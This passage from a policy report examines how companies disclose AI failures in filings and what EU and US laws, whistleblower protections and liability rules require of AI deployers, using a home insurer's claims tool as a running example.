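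The researchers also checked whether companies that list many risks would match many incidents by chance. They shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents within each year. After shuffling, 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms matched an earlier disclosure, compared with 62% and 1% in the actual data. Many of the matches for system failures could therefore result from companies listing many risks, but chance cannot explain why companies so rarely mention social harms.

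### Discrimination, and systems that companies only deploy

Filings covered fewer than half of the discrimination incidents. An incident led a company to start disclosing the risk in only one of 82 cases. Much of the disclosure came from Meta and Microsoft, while Amazon and Apple rarely mentioned discrimination.

Companies have recently become more willing to mention the risk that AI will harm groups or society through discrimination or toxic content. In the study, the share of such incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since then, though the later figure is based on only 62 incidents. These figures exclude economic harm.

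Companies' own AI failures do not seem to have caused most of the increase in risk disclosure. Companies began to disclose many kinds of AI risk at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Of the 972 times that a company first disclosed a type of risk, only 6% followed an incident of the same type at that company in the previous year. An insurer that wrote "our AI may be biased" would count as having disclosed the risk even if nobody had ever tested its claims tool.

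Companies that only deployed the system had disclosed the type of risk before the incident in 24% of cases, compared with 58% when they provided the system and 38% when they did both. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products. Companies that build AI probably also have more to say about it, because their revenue depends on it.

The sample limits how widely these results apply. It includes only incidents that reached the databases, so large companies in English-speaking countries are overrepresented, and five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents. Private companies such as OpenAI don't file these documents. An AI model assigned the labels, although it agreed closely with a human coder on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. A missing disclosure doesn't prove that a company broke the law, since one failure may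 be immaterial to a company as large as Alphabet.

### Why these records cannot isolate the effect of pay

A researcher could try to combine this study's data with companies' disclosures about executive pay. At the rates Pearl Meyer and Mercer found (2% and 14%), about 7 to 46 of the 328 companies would tie executive pay to AI. The 33 incidents that companies reported themselves are too few for a reliable comparison, and a few very large companies would dominate it.

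The terms of executive pay also show little about what the claims manager would lose by reporting a failure. Lawyers and senior executives decide what goes into a filing, so an omission doesn't show whether she told anyone.

The main problem with the databases is that they leave out failures nobody disclosed, and a larger sample would not solve it. An insurer may have no entries because its AI tool is reliable or because its staff don't report the tool's failures.

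### What the EU requires deployers to report

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The deployer must also monitor the system and stop using it if there is reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include those for listed uses, such as hiring, and those that are part of certain regulated products.

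Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, the provider normally has at most 15 days, but only 10 if someone has died and two if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. The law firm Freshfields says a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it cannot reach the provider, for example because the provider has not answered within 24 hours.

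These deadlines start when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. A firm that never checks its system may therefore never face a deadline, although failing to monitor the system could itself break Article 26.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the AI Act to postpone Article 26 until 2 December 2027 for systems with the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. It did not postpone Article 73, which still applies from 2 August 2026, the general start date in *Article 113*. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until the later dates. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the later dates for incident reporting too. In practice, deployers do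 not yet seem to have a duty under the Act to report failures.

Many systems will remain outside these rules even after they apply. The rules cover a system in use before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although different rules apply to systems for public authorities. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not handling home insurance claims, so the claims tool would probably not be covered at all.

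The same amendments may make fairness problems easier to find, because they let deployers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An insurer can now less easily justify avoiding fairness tests by saying it is not allowed to use such data.

### What US laws require

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required deployers to tell the state's attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a high-risk system had discriminated against people, but the law never took effect. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

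Colorado's new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* lists transparency, disclosure and record-keeping duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. People who receive an unfavourable decision can sometimes have a person reconsider it, according to the privacy group EPIC, but many industries are exempt. These duties could give rejected applicants information about their own cases, but they do not appear to require a deployer to report a failing system to the state.

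Other US rules cover particular uses, such as medical devices and, in New York City, hiring tools. The state laws on frontier AI (the most advanced models) apply only to developers.

| Law | Who must report AI failures to the authorities | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Formally applies, but probably has no practical effect until the same dates |
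| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Apparently nobody | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has passed a similar frontier AI law, SB 315. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the California and New York laws cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and do not require developers to publish their reports. An insurer that uses a frontier model to sort claims would have no duty to report under either law.

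### Protection for whistleblowers

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU AI Act has extended the EU's Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive protects employees who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true, and it generally requires firms with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel. If an employee is penalised after reporting, the employer must prove that the report was not the reason. This would have helped the Wells Fargo branch managers, whose employer could point to other reasons for dismissing them.

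The EU whistleblower directive protects only reports of certain breaches of EU law, so the AI Act gives no protection to a handler who reports drift that breaks no rule. Most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems do not yet apply, so employees have fewer breaches of it to report for now. A handler could still be protected for reporting a breach of another law that the directive covers, such as data protection law.

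In the United States, whistleblower protection depends on what employees report and where they work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, so it might cover someone who reports that executives lied to investors about an AI system's accuracy. Federal employment law protects people who oppose discrimination at work, which could include objecting to a biased hiring tool. California's SB 53 protects frontier developers' employees who are responsible for managing critical safety risks, but not a claims handler at an insurer. In 2025, senators proposed an AI Whistleblower Protection Act that would have covered employees much more widely.

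All of these laws are mainly about retaliation, so they would not make up for a lost bonus.

### Do outside duties change what happens inside firms?

Some of the best evidence that disclosure rules affect firms comes from mining. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed companies that operate US mines to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public elsewhere, so researchers could study the effect of showing them to investors. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not have to file such reports, and found that the requirement reduced injuries by about 13% and safety citations by about 11%.

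Mine operators report injuries to the regulator themselves, so fewer recorded injuries could mean either safer mines or less reporting. Safer mines are the more likely explanation because citations also fell, and inspectors issue those, so miners cannot reduce them just by keeping quiet. The study is good evidence that publicity can change how firms behave, but it is only indirect evidence about reporting inside them because it did not measure whether miners became more willing to report.

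Allmendinger and colleagues cite research with a similar result for AI, in which providers reduced the differences in their systems' error rates between groups after an independent audit made those differences public. The auditors found the problem, so no employee had to report it.

Mine operators also had to record injuries before the new duty began, and government inspectors visited their mines. Most AI deployers are not required to log failures and have no inspector. An insurer that had to publish the number of AI failures it knew about might therefore improve its claims tool, or it might avoid finding out about failures.

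Requiring companies to disclose risks can also produce more text without more information. Allmendinger and colleagues describe research which found that US companies' warnings about cyberattacks were at first somewhat associated with later security breaches. After the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies began to include these warnings whether or not they faced much risk, and the association weakened.

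### When liability discourages records

Making firms legally liable for AI failures gives them a reason to prevent failures, but it can also discourage them from recording failures. Under the new Colorado law, deployers and developers can be liable for discrimination in proportion to their share of the fault, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Contracts between them cannot remove either one's liability for its own violations. An insurer therefore has more reason to check the AI tools it buys, but customers could use the results against it, just as rejected job applicants could use a hiring audit against an employer.

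Suppose the home insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that customers will sue over misrouted claims. A log showing that it knew about the errors would raise the damages from $1 million to $4 million, so keeping the log would cost it $300,000 on average. If the log would save only $200,000 by helping staff fix errors sooner, the insurer would be better off without it. With a fine of $20,000 for each violation, it would have to expect at least five fines to make up the $100,000 difference.

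Liability could also give firms a reason to keep records. A log showing that staff corrected each error promptly may help an insurer defend itself, and a court may treat missing records as suspicious. It is unclear how often liability leads firms that use AI to record less, because unrecorded failures are hard to study.

US securities law creates a similar problem for disclosure to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues explain that investors generally cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule when a company leaves something out. But a company can face legal claims if it describes a risk as only possible after the harm has happened. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the misuse of users' data. Once an insurer has told investors that its AI "may" make mistakes, each serious failure that staff report gives its lawyers another reason to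 ask whether that statement has become misleading.

Lawmakers could reduce this conflict by requiring firms to keep a log of failures and giving the log a safe harbour, as they could for hiring audits. The safe harbour could cover only failures that the insurer records within a few days and promptly corrects, and customers could still use their own claim files as evidence.
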